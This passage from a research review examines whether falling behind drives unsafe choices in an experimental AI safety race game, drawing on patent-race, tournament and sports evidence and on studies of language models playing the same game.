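The regression also assumes that every half step has the same effect on the log-odds, whether the player is ahead or behind. *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (Liu, Liu and Xu, 2025) lists such restrictive assumptions about the shape of a relationship among the common weaknesses of interaction models. Under this assumption, a negative slope could come from trailing players who speed up, from leaders who slow down, or from both, and only the first would justify the title. Fernández Domingos and Han suspect that Unsafe play rises once a player falls far enough behind,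 but a straight line cannot show such a threshold. Separate estimates for players ahead and players behind would be more informative.

### Why leaders tend to be people who choose Unsafe

Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so those who tend to choose it will be overrepresented among leaders. This *composition problem* can make being ahead seem to cause recklessness when it has no effect, or hide the effect when being ahead makes players more cautious.

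In a hypothetical population, half of all people choose Unsafe 80% of the time, the other half choose it 40% of the time, and nobody pays attention to the race. After one round between strangers, a player is ahead only if they chose Unsafe and their rival chose Safe. Two thirds of these leaders belong to the 80% group, so leaders choose Unsafe 67% of the time in the second round. Three quarters of the trailing players belong to the 40% group, so trailing players choose it 50% of the time. A regression on the lead alone would give a coefficient of about +0.69 per step, even though position affects no one's choices.

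Now suppose that everyone does respond to position, and is 5 percentage points more likely to choose Unsafe when behind and 5 points less likely when ahead. Leaders would choose it 62% of the time and trailing players 55%. Leaders would still look more reckless, even though everyone takes more risk when behind.

*Humans Are More Diverse* found that winners in the human experiment chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. This cannot show that leading makes people reckless, because the rules guarantee that the player with more Unsafe choices wins. It does give an idea of how close the races were, since 16 points over nine rounds is about one and a half Unsafe choices, or a final gap of roughly 0.7 steps. With a gap that size, the −0.296 coefficient would change a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 45% for the player ahead or 55% for the player behind.

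Because of the composition problem, the published estimates may understate the researchers' case. Adding the first-round action, which captures some of a person's general tendency, lowers the coefficient on the lead in both versions of the regression, as expected if differences between people were hiding some of the leaders' caution. A single action is a crude measure of that tendency, so a better measure might lower the coefficient further.

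Such differences can distort results a good deal. In data on whether people worked more than 1,000 hours a year, *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (2021) found that ignoring lasting differences between people roughly doubled the estimated effect of the previous year's employment.

The preregistered regression gives each pair its own baseline, but this does not solve the problem, because the lead differs between the two players in a pair. Giving each person a baseline would come closer. However, the data contain only eight or nine usable choices per person, and estimating hundreds of baselines from so few choices each can bias the other results.

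More elaborate methods may not be enough either. Shin (2025), in *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Process and Unobserved Heterogeneity*, studied regressions in which people differ in lasting ways and one predictor depends on their own past choices, as a lead does. Shin proved that, without further assumptions, the data may not determine the effects, however many rounds the researcher observes. The race does not fit Shin's model exactly, because the model lets the predictor move between any two values, while a lead can change by only half a step per round. But the basic difficulty is the same, and randomly assigning a head start would avoid it.

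Another bias could work in the researchers' favour. A player who is behind has necessarily faced a rival who chose Unsafe more often than they did. If that player is punishing one of the rival's earlier moves, and doesn't care who is winning, this would appear in the regressions as an effect of race position, because the only rival move the regressions include is the last one.

### Fear and calculation

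Even a reliable negative slope would not show that people were afraid, because a player who feels nothing may have good reason to take more risk when behind. For example, a player in the ninth round might know that it is the last, have chosen Unsafe in four of the first eight rounds, have earned 12 units, and think the rival is equally likely to choose either option. The table shows how many more units this player would earn on average from Unsafe than from Safe.

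| Position before the last round | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step behind | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Half a step behind | 24.6 | 15.7 | 10.3 |
| Level | 47.8 | 30.1 | 19.4 |
| Half a step ahead | 24.0 | 11.7 | 4.4 |
| One step ahead | 0.1 | −6.6 | −10.6 |

At 60% and 90%, a player who is one step ahead should choose Safe, because the prize is already certain and another Unsafe choice only makes a setback more likely. A player who is half a step behind should choose Unsafe, which offers the only chance of a tie. A player who is a full step behind cannot win or tie, but should still choose Unsafe for the extra 1.4 units, since losers face no setback. The payoffs, rather than fear, lead trailing players in this example to take more risk than clear leaders.

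The incentive is strongest when the players are level, not when one has fallen behind. The numbers would differ in a real race, where players do not know which round is the last, but the effect of position on earnings is still unlikely to be linear.

The equilibrium at 90% in Fernández Domingos and Han's own model supports the same point. A Conditionally Safe player who meets an Always Unsafe rival stays half a step behind throughout, and the researchers explain that "deliberately staying behind is safer than winning" when the danger is this large. An observer who saw the trailing player keep choosing Unsafe might conclude that they were desperate to catch up. None of the model's four strategies depends on the gap, so the model's fit to the data is not evidence that position matters.

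In other models, incentives alone lead to risk-taking. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses two states racing to use a technology that could cause a disaster for both. When the states are highly hostile and the trailing state is fairly close to the leader in capability, the trailing state cuts corners to gain an advantage. It does not do so when it is too far behind to have much chance of winning. This second result would not apply to the experiment, where a player with no hope of winning can choose Unsafe at no risk to themselves. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), two competitors differ only in their starting positions, and both take the risky option when its return is high enough. A payoff large enough to tempt the trailing player may therefore also tempt the leader.

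People may also dislike earning less than someone else, whether or not a prize is at stake. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (2024) describes an experiment by Schwerter in which people took more risk after seeing that a peer had earned more. The peer's earnings were fixed beforehand, so participants were not in a race and could not fall further behind.

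A player who seems anxious about losing the AI race could instead be annoyed about having less money than the other player, and the game cannot separate the two motives. When one player chooses Unsafe and the other Safe, the first gains half a step on the second and earns 1.8 units more for the round. When both choose the same action, the gaps in position and round earnings stay the same. Each half step of lead therefore comes with exactly 1.8 units of extra round earnings, and players see both on the screen.

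The experiment did not measure emotion, and the closing survey did not ask whether people were worried about falling behind. Some may have mentioned this worry in their written answers, but the researchers are leaving those answers out of the public dataset.

The existing choices could still provide a partial test of whether people are calculating or simply afraid of losing. In the table above, a clear leader has a strong reason to choose Safe at a maximum risk of 90% and almost none at 10%. If people are calculating, leaders should be noticeably more careful than trailing players at 90%, with a smaller difference at 10%. A simple fear of losing would not obviously be weaker at 10%. The published regressions cannot distinguish between these explanations because they assume that the lead has the same effect at all three levels of risk.

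### How far the title's claim holds

The title is easiest to defend if "falling behind" means the moment when a player chooses Safe and the rival chooses Unsafe. In both the full and the preregistered regressions, a typical player is about 20 percentage points more likely to choose Unsafe after losing half a step this way than after gaining half a step, a large difference for this experiment.

But in the regressions, the last moves account for this difference, not the gap. If the players had made the same moves but were level afterwards, both regressions would predict a slightly larger difference. This is the same evidence that supports reciprocity, so it cannot also count as evidence about position.

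Comparing players who fell behind with players who stayed level gives inconclusive results. In the full regression, a player is slightly more likely to choose Unsafe after both players chose it and stayed level than after falling behind. This suggests that people respond to the rival's move whether or not it puts them behind. In the preregistered regression, the difference is reversed, which fits the researchers' explanation better. The paper does not report a test of either difference.

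Few people seem to be guided mainly by how far ahead or behind they are. *Humans Are More Diverse* placed only 5.6% of participants in a loosely defined group named for trying to catch up, though people in the other groups may also respond to being behind.

The title is therefore stronger than the results. After both players chose Safe, those behind were probably somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe than those ahead, but this comes from an exploratory analysis with borderline p-values. After both chose Unsafe, the estimates are in the opposite direction. The word "drives" also implies a cause, which these regressions cannot establish. It is still quite possible that falling behind has a substantial effect that the composition problem hides.

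## What patent-race and tournament experiments show about leaders and laggards

A person who falls behind in a race might gamble, work harder or give up. It is hard to tell which from Fernández Domingos and Han's data, partly because the people who get ahead in their race tend to be those who choose Unsafe. Economists have studied leaders and laggards for much longer, in experiments on patent races and tournaments. In some of these experiments the researchers decide who starts ahead, and in others luck plays a large part, so a lead is weaker evidence of the leader's character.

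### Effort and risk

Most patent-race experiments measure effort. Players decide how much to spend on research in each round, and they lose what they spend if the rival finishes first. Other tournament experiments measure risk-taking by letting players choose between a steady result and one that could be very good or very bad.

A laggard may spend less on research but take more risk. A battery firm that falls six months behind, for example, might halve its research budget and put everything that remains into an untested chemistry that will probably fail. An economist would need to look at both the budget and the choice of chemistry to see that the firm had cut its spending but not given up.

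In *Grind or Gamble?*, Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2020) let people pay separately for a higher average result and for a wider spread of results. People bought more spread when the winner took the whole prize. Those who bought more of one also tended to buy more of the other, but this pattern across people does not imply that someone who falls behind will change both in the same direction.

Choosing Unsafe in the safety race moves a player forward, as effort does, and adds to the danger, as a gamble does. Unlike effort, it pays more than the alternative in every round. A patent racer who loses hope can save money by spending nothing, but a player who loses hope in the safety race earns most by choosing Unsafe, because losers face no setback. Discouragement would therefore show up as lower spending in a patent race and as more Unsafe choices in the safety race.

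### Effort in patent races

A 1987 theory by Harris and Vickers predicts that the leader in a patent race with several stages will invest more than the follower. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested the theory in the laboratory and found only limited support. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were close behind, and a wider gap did not turn the race into a monopoly. Tied players invested more as they neared the finish, but investment generally rose with progress, so the tie may have had little to do with the increase.

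How close the rivals were mattered more in races that continue after somebody wins. *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small rule changes determine whether the rivals keep competing or one stays ahead for good. People's behaviour changed much less than predicted, and in most treatments one player became an entrenched leader.

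An earlier version, *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (2006), reports that investment was highest when rivals were close. The researchers concluded that this mostly did not come from a desire to beat the other player. They could explain it with a model in which people usually choose the more profitable option but sometimes make mistakes. Close races may therefore bring out more effort because an extra step is worth more in them, even if no one is afraid of falling behind.

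In both experiments, players' own investments helped determine who led. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, assigned the starting positions instead. Their 94 participants each played ten races, each against a new opponent, for 470 races in all. The first player to collect 16 knowledge points won 20 units of experimental money. In each round a player could buy no points, one point for 0.2 units or two points for 0.8, and if both players bought something, each received a free extra point. Some pairs started level and others started two or four points apart. The player who was behind, or both players if they were level, started with zero points in the long races and eight in the short ones.

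In equilibrium, level players both buy two points a round. When the gap is two points or more, the follower buys nothing and the leader buys one point a round until the finish. The leader could answer any burst of spending by the follower, so the follower would only be wasting money. People's average purchases followed the predicted order, but followers did not give up completely:

| Position at the start of the round | Long races | Short races |
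|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

About 95% of the players who started ahead won. Players earned some of the leads in the table during the race, but Kassab and Xie compared each person's effort when ahead with their effort when level or behind. Differences between ambitious and half-hearted people therefore cannot explain the ranking.

Followers also seem to have learned to give up. In the long races, followers bought an average of 1.10 points a round when those races came first in the session, but only 0.59 when they came second. Followers' purchases in the short races hardly depended on the order. Participants in the safety race raced only once, so they had no chance to learn from an earlier race.

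Kassab and Xie also found that people invested much more after a round in which both players received the free point. They interpret this as a response to the benefit of shared knowledge. But the free point appears only when both players have just invested, so people may instead have been responding to the rival's investment or repeating their own. The same difficulty arises with last moves in the safety race.

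The reward for catching up matters as well as the distance. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, also assigned starting positions. A player who was one step ahead received a full monopoly profit each round, and the player behind received nothing. Level players divided the whole profit, divided half of it or received nothing, depending on how much competition the treatment allowed. If the monopoly profit is 100 units, the gains from moving up one step are:

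| Competition between level players | Laggard draws level | Level player takes the lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Intermediate | 25 | 75 |
| Full | 0 | 100 |

More competition reduces the reward for catching up and raises the reward for getting ahead. In an experiment by Aghion and colleagues, it made level players invest more and laggards invest less, as the theory predicts. Because taking the lead is worth more under competition, a laggard still has a reason to draw level if enough time remains to get ahead afterward. The researchers therefore also varied the expected length of the game, giving each round either an 80% or a 10% chance of being the last. Competition discouraged laggards more when the game was likely to be short.

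Followers can also try harder than leaders. In *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022), players could pay in each period for a random draw that represented the quality of a new invention. The best single draw won the prize, so a follower could overtake the leader with one lucky draw instead of catching up step by step.

The incentives in the last period show why this makes a difference. Let *v* be the prize, *c* the cost of a draw and *F* the chance that a new draw falls short of the leader's score. If two players are competing and both are considering a last draw, its value to each, given that the other player draws, is:

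*follower: v(1 − F²)/2 − c*

*leader: v(1 − F)²/2 − c*

With a prize of 100 and an *F* of one half, a draw is worth 37.5 units to the follower and 12.5 to the leader, before the cost. The leader gains only if the new draw beats their current score and the follower's draw would have beaten that score too. When *F* rises to 0.9, a draw is worth only 9.5 to the follower and 0.5 to the leader. Hudja and colleagues found both patterns in people's behaviour, with followers searching more than leaders and everyone searching less as the leading score rose.

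Risk preference mattered in this contest, as people who had made more cautious choices in a separate paid task bought fewer draws. The cost of a draw is certain and the reward is not, so buying fewer is clearly the cautious choice. But in the safety race, choosing Safe can be a gamble that the rival will show restraint, which may be one reason why lottery choices did not predict behaviour there.

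### Tournaments in which players choose their risk

*Myopic risk-taking in tournaments* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2012) gives the clearest laboratory evidence that people gamble when behind. In the experiment, 120 students at the University of Stavanger competed in groups of three for nine rounds. In each round, every student received 100 units and could bet any part of them. A bet had a two-thirds chance of losing and otherwise won two and a half times the stake. The student with the most money at the end received 600 Norwegian kroner, and the other two received only their participation fee.

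Half of the students placed a new bet each round and saw how the others had done. Among them, leaders bet an average of 47 units and trailing players bet 68. After adjusting for the previous bet, the distance behind and the student's sex, trailing players bet an estimated 41 units more than leaders. The distance behind had a small effect, and each additional 100 units raised the bet by about 3.5 units.

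Leaders may be more cautious partly because cautious people are more likely to take the lead early. If three players place different bets in the first round, the one with the smallest bet leads whenever both of the others lose, which happens four times in nine. Cautious people therefore get more than their equal share of one third of the early leads, whereas in the safety race bold players get ahead. Adjusting for the previous bet should remove part of this bias, and luck removes more of it in later rounds. The bias is also unlikely to explain the whole difference, which is large.

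Students who could bet every round staked more in the tournament, averaging 60 units compared with 49 when each was paid only for their own results. The researchers suggest that people may dislike trailing more than they enjoy leading, which is close to the fear of falling behind that Fernández Domingos and Han propose. Their evidence is indirect. In the tournament, students who had to fix their bets for three rounds at a time bet less than the others early on, perhaps because a bad run could leave them far behind. In the journal version of the paper, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2014) describe the effect of more frequent feedback on tournament risk-taking only as a tendency.

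People also take risks in tournaments when they have no good reason to. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) designed tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10% of people followed this strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Participants took less risk when the researchers stopped showing them the winners' decisions or reduced the number of contestants. Calculation cannot explain this behaviour, but participants may have been copying successful gamblers.

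It is not always right for a leader to play safe, because the best choice depends on whether the rivals' luck is linked. Imagine a risky option whose results follow a bell curve and average the same as the safe option. If only the laggard takes it, the final gap has a variance of σ². If both players take it, the variance is:

*2σ²(1 − ρ)*

Here ρ is the correlation between the leader's and the laggard's results when both gamble. A leader wants the gap to vary as little as possible, and so should copy the laggard's gamble when ρ is above one half. For example, a leader who is one standard deviation (σ) ahead of a gambling rival wins 84% of the time by playing safe. Gambling as well lowers this to 76% if the two results are independent, but raises it to 99% if ρ is 0.9. Two firms that adopt the same untested chemistry will probably succeed or fail together, so the leader will probably stay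 ahead.

Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, modelled two-person contests with every possible degree of correlation between the outcomes of the players' risky choices, then ran the contests in the laboratory. They found that risk-taking depended crucially on this correlation and on the size of the lead, and that people mostly behaved as the theory predicted. Lee and Wang (2012), in *Rational Long Shot in Dynamic Tournament with Interim Performance Feedback*, built a model in which leaders as well as trailing players sometimes have good reason to take risks. Their participants followed its predictions 78% of the time.

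### The size of the gap, the prizes and the time left

Data from professional sport show how these incentives work when the stakes are high. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Lifters have six attempts and announce the weight before each one. A heavier weight scores more if the lift succeeds but is more likely to fail, so the announced weight measures the risk a lifter takes separately from their performance.

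Weightlifters announced heavier weights as their rank fell from first to sixth, then lighter weights further down the ranking. Lifters in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than they would have in first, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Lifters in about 17th place or lower took no more risk than leaders. A lifter just outside the medal places can win a medal with one good lift, but a lifter in 20th place has little chance of winning one, whatever weight they attempt.

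The prizes affected this pattern. The largest differences between neighbouring places were between first and second and between third and fourth, where a medal is at stake. Announcements also depended on the distance to the nearest rivals. Lifters close behind one rival and well ahead of the next announced about 1.2 kg more than lifters with close rivals on both sides. Those with a distant rival ahead and a close one behind announced about 1.2 kg less.

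These results come from comparing the same athlete at different stages of the same competition, which removes much of the composition problem. In the data on successful lifts, that problem was serious enough to reverse the result. In a simpler analysis, athletes in sixth place were about 5 percentage points less likely to lift a given weight than athletes in first. When Genakos and Pagliero accounted for each athlete's form in each competition, their preferred methods showed that athletes in sixth place were at least 10 points more likely to succeed. Strong athletes tend to be near the top, and this had hidden the fact that athletes perform worse there, possibly because of the pressure.

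Biathlon comes closer to a choice between speed and safety. Biathletes ski several laps and stop between laps to shoot at targets, and those who arrive out of breath shoot less accurately. Gürtler, Struct and Thon (*Competition and Risk-Taking*, 2022) used data from 130 World Cup races to study how fast athletes skied just before the last round of shooting. Athletes who skied this section one standard deviation faster (about three seconds in one men's race) missed about 6% more shots.

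In their model, a competitor's result is:

*result = starting position + speed − mistakes*

Working faster causes more mistakes, and the researchers assume that the average loss from mistakes exactly cancels the gain in speed. Going faster therefore makes the result more variable without improving it on average. Trailing competitors always go faster than they would without a prize to win, while leaders may go faster or slower. Trailing competitors slow down as the gap widens, and so do leaders, at least while the gap is small, so the danger in this model is greatest when everyone is close together.

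The biathletes behaved much as the model predicts. One rival within five seconds ahead made an athlete ski about 0.2 standard deviations faster, and one within five seconds behind had about a quarter of that effect. Athletes who described themselves as more willing to take risks also skied faster before shooting, but adjusting for risk preference did not change the effect of close rivals.

Slipstreams or encouragement could also make athletes ski faster in a group. Gürtler and colleagues doubt that either explains their result, because close rivals had a larger effect in the fourth lap, when tactics should matter less, than in the third. In any case, the effect on accidents was very small, since skiing 0.2 standard deviations faster would increase missed shots by only about 1%.

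A leader may need a substantial lead before slowing down is worthwhile. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024), a theoretical paper on contests between more than two fund managers, finds that all managers should begin by taking as much risk as possible. In the final period, the leader should switch to the least risk available only if the lead is large enough.

Less time can make a laggard invest less and gamble more. In Aghion and colleagues' experiment, laggards invested less in short games, where they had little chance to profit from drawing level. Among the Stavanger students who fixed their bets for three rounds at a time, trailing players gambled more near the end. In rounds four to six, they bet 45 units and leaders bet 62, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the last three rounds, they bet 77 and leaders bet 55. A trailing player with several rounds left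 can wait for the leader to have bad luck, but at the end has to take a chance.

Trailing does not always lead to more risk-taking. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* studied professional teams that met in two-stage contests with clear incentives. Theory suggests that the team behind after the first stage should take more risk in the second because it has nothing to lose, but the data did not support this.

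### What applies when the danger builds up

The low effort of followers in patent races does not suggest that laggards in the safety race will be careful, since choosing Safe would cost them money. The tournament results are a better guide, because trailing players in both kinds of contest have little to lose. For example, a player might choose Safe for four rounds while the rival chooses Unsafe, leaving the player two steps behind. If the player then chooses Unsafe for four rounds while the rival chooses Safe, they are level after eight rounds. The player has earned 12 units from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, and has chosen Unsafe half the time, so the setback risk is half the maximum. Average earnings, compared with staying Safe throughout, are:

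| Maximum risk | Catches up | Stays Safe and loses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58.9 | 6.4 |
| 60% | 43.4 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 6.4 |

At a maximum risk of 90%, the accumulated risk removes nearly half the value of catching up, but catching up is still far better than losing. A player who tries and fails to catch up still earns more than one who stays Safe. The gamble is therefore attractive to a laggard at every level of risk, as long as the rival might slow down.

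A leader in the safety race who matches every Unsafe move cannot be overtaken, because the gap stays the same when both players make the same move. In this respect the race resembles a tournament in which the rivals' results are perfectly correlated. But each Unsafe choice also makes the leader more likely to lose the prize after winning it, a risk that most tournament leaders do not face.

None of the experiments or sports above tests how people respond when a setback would take everything, as it does in the safety race. The Stavanger students could lose no more than the 100 units they received in each round. A weightlifter who fails keeps the score from earlier successful lifts, and a biathlete who misses a target skis an extra 150 metres. Leaders in the safety race therefore have more reason to be careful than leaders in these contests. The evidence that large leads make people cautious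 probably applies, but the strength of that effect when the danger is growing is unknown.

Time should have a weaker effect in the safety race, because the race ends at random and players never know which chance to catch up is their last. The late surge in betting among trailing students depended on knowing when the game would end. Laggards in the safety race may still become impatient, even without a deadline.

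The findings on close contests may be the most useful for explaining the safety race, whose winners finished only about 0.7 steps ahead on average. Most leaders therefore had too small a lead to protect by slowing down. Patent racers invested most when level, and biathletes took more risk with close rivals on either side. If people in the safety race responded the same way, Unsafe choices would be most common when the players were level and less common when either had a clear lead. The published regressions would miss this pattern because they assume that the gap has a linear effect.

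## Language models playing the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han took more than a year to collect 173 races, and each participant raced only once. A language model, an AI system that writes text in reply to written instructions (a *prompt*), can play as many races as a researcher can pay for. If models raced as people do, researchers could use them to test levels of danger, head starts and kinds of rival that would cost too much to test with people.

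*Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026) tested how closely models resemble people in this game. In each race, two copies of the same model played each other under the rules of the human experiment. Before every choice, each copy received a prompt with the round number, the maximum risk, the state of the race and both players' last actions. A separate program calculated progress and earnings, so a model's arithmetic mistakes could affect its choices but not how those choices were scored.

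### Testing comprehension first

A model can reply "Unsafe" without being able to work out what that choice will lead to, and the reply looks the same as a considered decision. In a repeated game, that reply also changes the state both players face in every later round. People had to pass a comprehension test before they raced, so the researchers gave a similar test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, before interpreting any behaviour. They collected 685 answers to variations on 41 questions.

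| Type of question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recalling a rule | 97% |
| Scoring a finished race | 53% |
| Working out the current state from past moves | 37% |
| Updating the state after a new round | 22% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 17% |

The model could repeat that Unsafe adds 1.5 steps, but it usually could not predict where the companies would stand after another round. During a race, the prompt supplies the current state, so the model does not have to work it out, but comparing the consequences of Safe and Unsafe still requires looking ahead. The model's accuracy across all questions was 52% without help and 76% when the prompt included a correct calculation.

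The model's play also depended on details that should not matter. The researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, and told the story of the race in several ways. Six comparisons between a story and a neutral version showed different play when P meant Safe but no difference when Q did, although the game was identical. The cause is unclear because the design did not fully separate the choice of letters from other differences between runs, and the model again failed the comprehension questions.

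These results apply to one small model, which was not among the seven whose races the researchers compared with the human data. The audit shows why a comprehension test is necessary, but it did not measure how well those seven models understood the game.

A good score also wouldn't guarantee that a model acts on what it knows. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave five models a shared-risk game like the climate experiments described earlier. Six copies of one model played together. As in those experiments, reaching the group's target was worthwhile only if the risk was above 50%. When asked which plan would earn more, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually gave the right answer, and changed it as the risk changed. Yet each copy contributed about half of its 40 units whether the risk was 10% or 90%.

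Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed as much when the risk was zero, and contributing could only cost them money, as they did when there was a risk. Their contributions fell to almost nothing once the prompt specified that only the player's own cash mattered. Human participants know they will take their earnings home, but a model has only the prompt to indicate what it is playing for. If the prompt leaves this out, the experiment may measure a habit of sharing equally instead of a response to risk.

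### Similar averages and different rules

The table gives each model's rate of Unsafe play over the first five rounds, averaged across the three risk levels. The other columns come from the same kind of classifier that the researchers used on the human data. They trained a separate one on each model's choices.

| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 | Strongest predictor and its share | Share for rival's last action |
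|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap (44%) | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last action (51%) | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Rival's last action (43%) | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Gap (33%) | 7% |
| Humans | 56% | Rival's last action (48%) | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk (35%) | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last action (34%) | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk (40%) | 7% |

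GPT-5.4-nano has the average rate of unsafe choices closest to that of people, within two points, but this does not make it a good substitute for them. The rival's last action, the best predictor of human choices, did little to help the classifier predict this model's choices, and no other feature predicted them well. More than half of the model's sequences of moves did not resemble any common pattern in the pooled data.

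Gemini 3 Flash's choices tracked the level of risk much more closely than people's did. It chose Unsafe every time at a maximum risk of 10%, 72% of the time at 60% and 54% at 90%. GPT-5-nano barely responded to risk, choosing Unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time, and the gap in the race was the strongest predictor of its choices. That is only weak evidence that position affected its choices, because it chose Safe so often that the classifier could not reliably identify its Unsafe choices.

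Both Claude models seem to respond to their rival, as people do, but for Claude Opus 5 this is a by-product of its response to the level of danger. Both copies almost always chose Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10% and Safe at 90%, so their choices usually matched at those levels. The model's overall Unsafe rate of one third implies that it almost never chose Unsafe at 60% either.

The classifier could predict the next choice equally well from the maximum risk, the rival's last action or the player's own last action, and it split the weight among them (30%, 43% and 26%). The gap between the players received no weight, because players who always make the same move stay tied. Within each level of risk, the rival's behaviour hardly varied, so the races contain almost no information about how Claude Opus 5 would respond to a rival who acted differently.

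Its choices happen to be the best ones for the pair, given the 13% threshold calculated earlier. A player facing an exact copy of itself has good reason to expect the copy to make the same choice, unlike a person facing a stranger. But a simple rule of taking small risks and avoiding large ones would produce the same moves.

*Humans Are More Diverse* describes Claude Sonnet 5 as the only model to match the human ordering of predictors, but only the strongest predictor is the same. The player's own last action was the weakest predictor for people and the second strongest for Claude Sonnet 5, as one would expect if the two copies of the model often chose the same action.

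In a different risky task, a language model again resembled people on average but followed a different decision rule. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared 764 people with 800 runs of Llama-3.3-70B in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*. Partners each chose how far to advance towards larger rewards and greater danger, and the midpoint of their choices decided the outcome for both. In both groups, bold and cautious partners moved closer together. People also adjusted to their partner's latest move, but the study detected no such adjustment in the model.

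The seven models also varied less from race to race than people did from person to person. The human participants showed all eleven of the early-play patterns described above, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's runs fell into three. This is partly because the human data come from 340 different people, while 60 runs of one model are more like 60 races by the same person.

A study's result can depend on which model it uses. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), Cobben, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models one-off dilemmas about AI risks, including arms races. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the cooperative option 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2% of the time. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues let users base their trust on a regulator's reputation. Trust and safe development then became more common among GPT-4o agents, but trust stayed low among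 Mistral Large agents.

### Risk personas

The researchers also added a *persona* to the prompt, a sentence describing the company's executive. The six versions ran from very cautious to very bold and corresponded to the six gambles in the human lottery task. Moving from the most cautious label to the boldest raised Unsafe play by the following amounts:

| Model | Rise in Unsafe play (percentage points) |
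|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.3 |

Among people, lottery choices had almost no relationship with Unsafe play. The two studies varied different things, so the contrast does not show that risk preference affects models more than people. The lottery task records people's choices without telling them how to behave, whereas a persona gives the model instructions that the prompt repeats before every choice. The closest human equivalent would be to tell some participants to play as a reckless executive and others as a cautious one, and a large difference between the two groups would show that people can follow instructions.

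A fairer comparison would first observe how a model gambles without a label, then check whether this predicts how it races. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) took the first step by comparing six models' risk-taking across three tasks. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with poker. GPT-5.4 voluntarily entered about 45% of hands, while the most cautious models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, entered about 18% to 23%. Most of the six models kept their style against different opponents. Neither study tested whether these tendencies carry over to a race.

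Even then, a researcher would have little variation to work with. Okada and colleagues added personas to Llama-3.3-70B because, without them, the spread in risk preference across runs was only about half the human spread. A correlation across seven models would rest on only seven independent cases, however many races each model played.

### Races with three to five players

Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also played in larger groups, again against copies of themselves. Each combination of model, group size and maximum risk had ten races.

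| Players | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model's rate of Unsafe choices rose or fell steadily as the group grew. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe far more often here than in the two-player races, where its rate was between 50% and 58%. However, the researchers ran the two sets of races separately and without matching conditions, so the extra rivals may not explain the difference.

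A larger group also changes the incentives. The market stays at 4 units a round, so each company's share shrinks as more join, but choosing Safe still costs 1 unit. The researchers' payoff formula gives these earnings per player, with the last column assuming a nine-round race:

| Players | Round earnings if all choose Safe | Round earnings if all choose Unsafe | Maximum risk above which all Safe beats all Unsafe |
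|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 26% |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 33% |

If all five companies in a group choose Safe, they lose money in every round before the prize. If models behave differently in groups of five than in groups of three, the cause could therefore be lower earnings rather than the number of rivals. The prompt is also longer with more players, which gives a model more information to process.

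Adding actors had a more consistent effect in a conflict game reported in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026). It raised the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 81%, and the share rose in all four models. That game has no trade-off between speed and safety, so the result does not show how adding actors would affect the race.

In the larger races, GPT-5-nano without a persona chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was strictly last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. This seems to suggest that falling behind encourages unsafe choices, and the composition problem would tend to produce the opposite pattern. But until someone chooses Unsafe, every player is tied and counts as a leader. A player can be strictly last only after others have chosen Unsafe, so the model may have been reacting to their moves rather than to its own position.

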